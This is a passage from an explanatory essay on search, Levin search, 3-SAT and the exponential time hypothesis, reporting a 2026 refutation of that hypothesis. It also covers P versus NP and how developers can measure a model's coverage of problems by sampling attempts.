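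A trained model can use the problem to guide its search, whereas Levin search uses it only to check answers. If a problem's structure always made its solution quick to find, a good enough model could avoid long searches. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems need, try to determine whether such structure always exists.

The standard example is 3-SAT. The solver is given *n* variables that can each be true or false and a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", and must find values that satisfy every condition. Checking one answer is easy, but there are 2ⁿ possible answers. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) time, for some fixed *c* above zero. If the hypothesis is true, no training method can produce a model that solves every 3-SAT problem in much less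 than exponential time.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new algorithm's running time is roughly

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis that an internal Claude model discovered. The exponent in the algorithm's running time still grows with the number of variables, *n*, but more slowly than *n* itself. The hypothesis is therefore no longer a reason to think search must take exponential time.

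This doesn't make search easy. If we ignore the unknown constant in the formula and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97*n*, hardly less than *n*. Fortnow adds that the algorithm doesn't improve on existing methods for some other problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

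The larger question of whether P equals NP remains open. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, where "quick" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch lists reasons to believe that P does not equal NP. Many people have failed to find a fast method for 3-SAT and similar problems, and a single success would make every problem in NP quick to solve. Gasarch does not regard either reason as a proof. Researchers' long failure to find a faster algorithm had also supported the exponential time hypothesis.

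If P does not equal NP, no training method could produce a model that solves every problem in NP by writing chains of moderate length, because a model with fixed weights that writes such chains is itself a fast algorithm. If the model makes random choices, the argument needs a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that allows for them. This limit applies to the hardest cases as problems grow without bound, so it is little help in predicting whether a model can solve a particular puzzle or prove a particular theorem.

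If P equals NP, Levin search already solves every solvable instance of an NP problem in polynomial time, because the fast algorithm is among the programs it runs. By the same reasoning, the October result implies that Levin search, published in 1973, has always run in subexponential time on 3-SAT problems that have a solution, although nobody knew this for 53 years. But if the fast algorithm takes 10,000 bits to write down, Levin search is slower than it by a constant factor of about 10³⁰¹⁰.

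### What training can offer

Training can raise *p* on problems like those the model practised on, and often on problems that share methods with them. It can also teach a model to recognise when a problem has a small search space and to write a program that checks all of it, as with the 120 pairs of variables in the experiment by Hu, Roshan and Varma. That guarantees full coverage, provided the model has reduced the problem correctly. The guarantee comes from the program, so it is just as strong if a weaker model or a person wrote it.

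For everything else, a developer can measure coverage. Suppose a model gets 64 attempts at each of 1,000 new problems, chosen at random from some source, and solves 900 of them at least once. Its coverage on that source is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 88% to 92%. The figure applies to that model with those settings, that number of attempts and an equally good verifier. It does not show whether the model will solve any particular problem, and it sets no lower limit on coverage of problems from another source. A model that covers 90% of competition problems might cover half of the open questions in a research field, or none.
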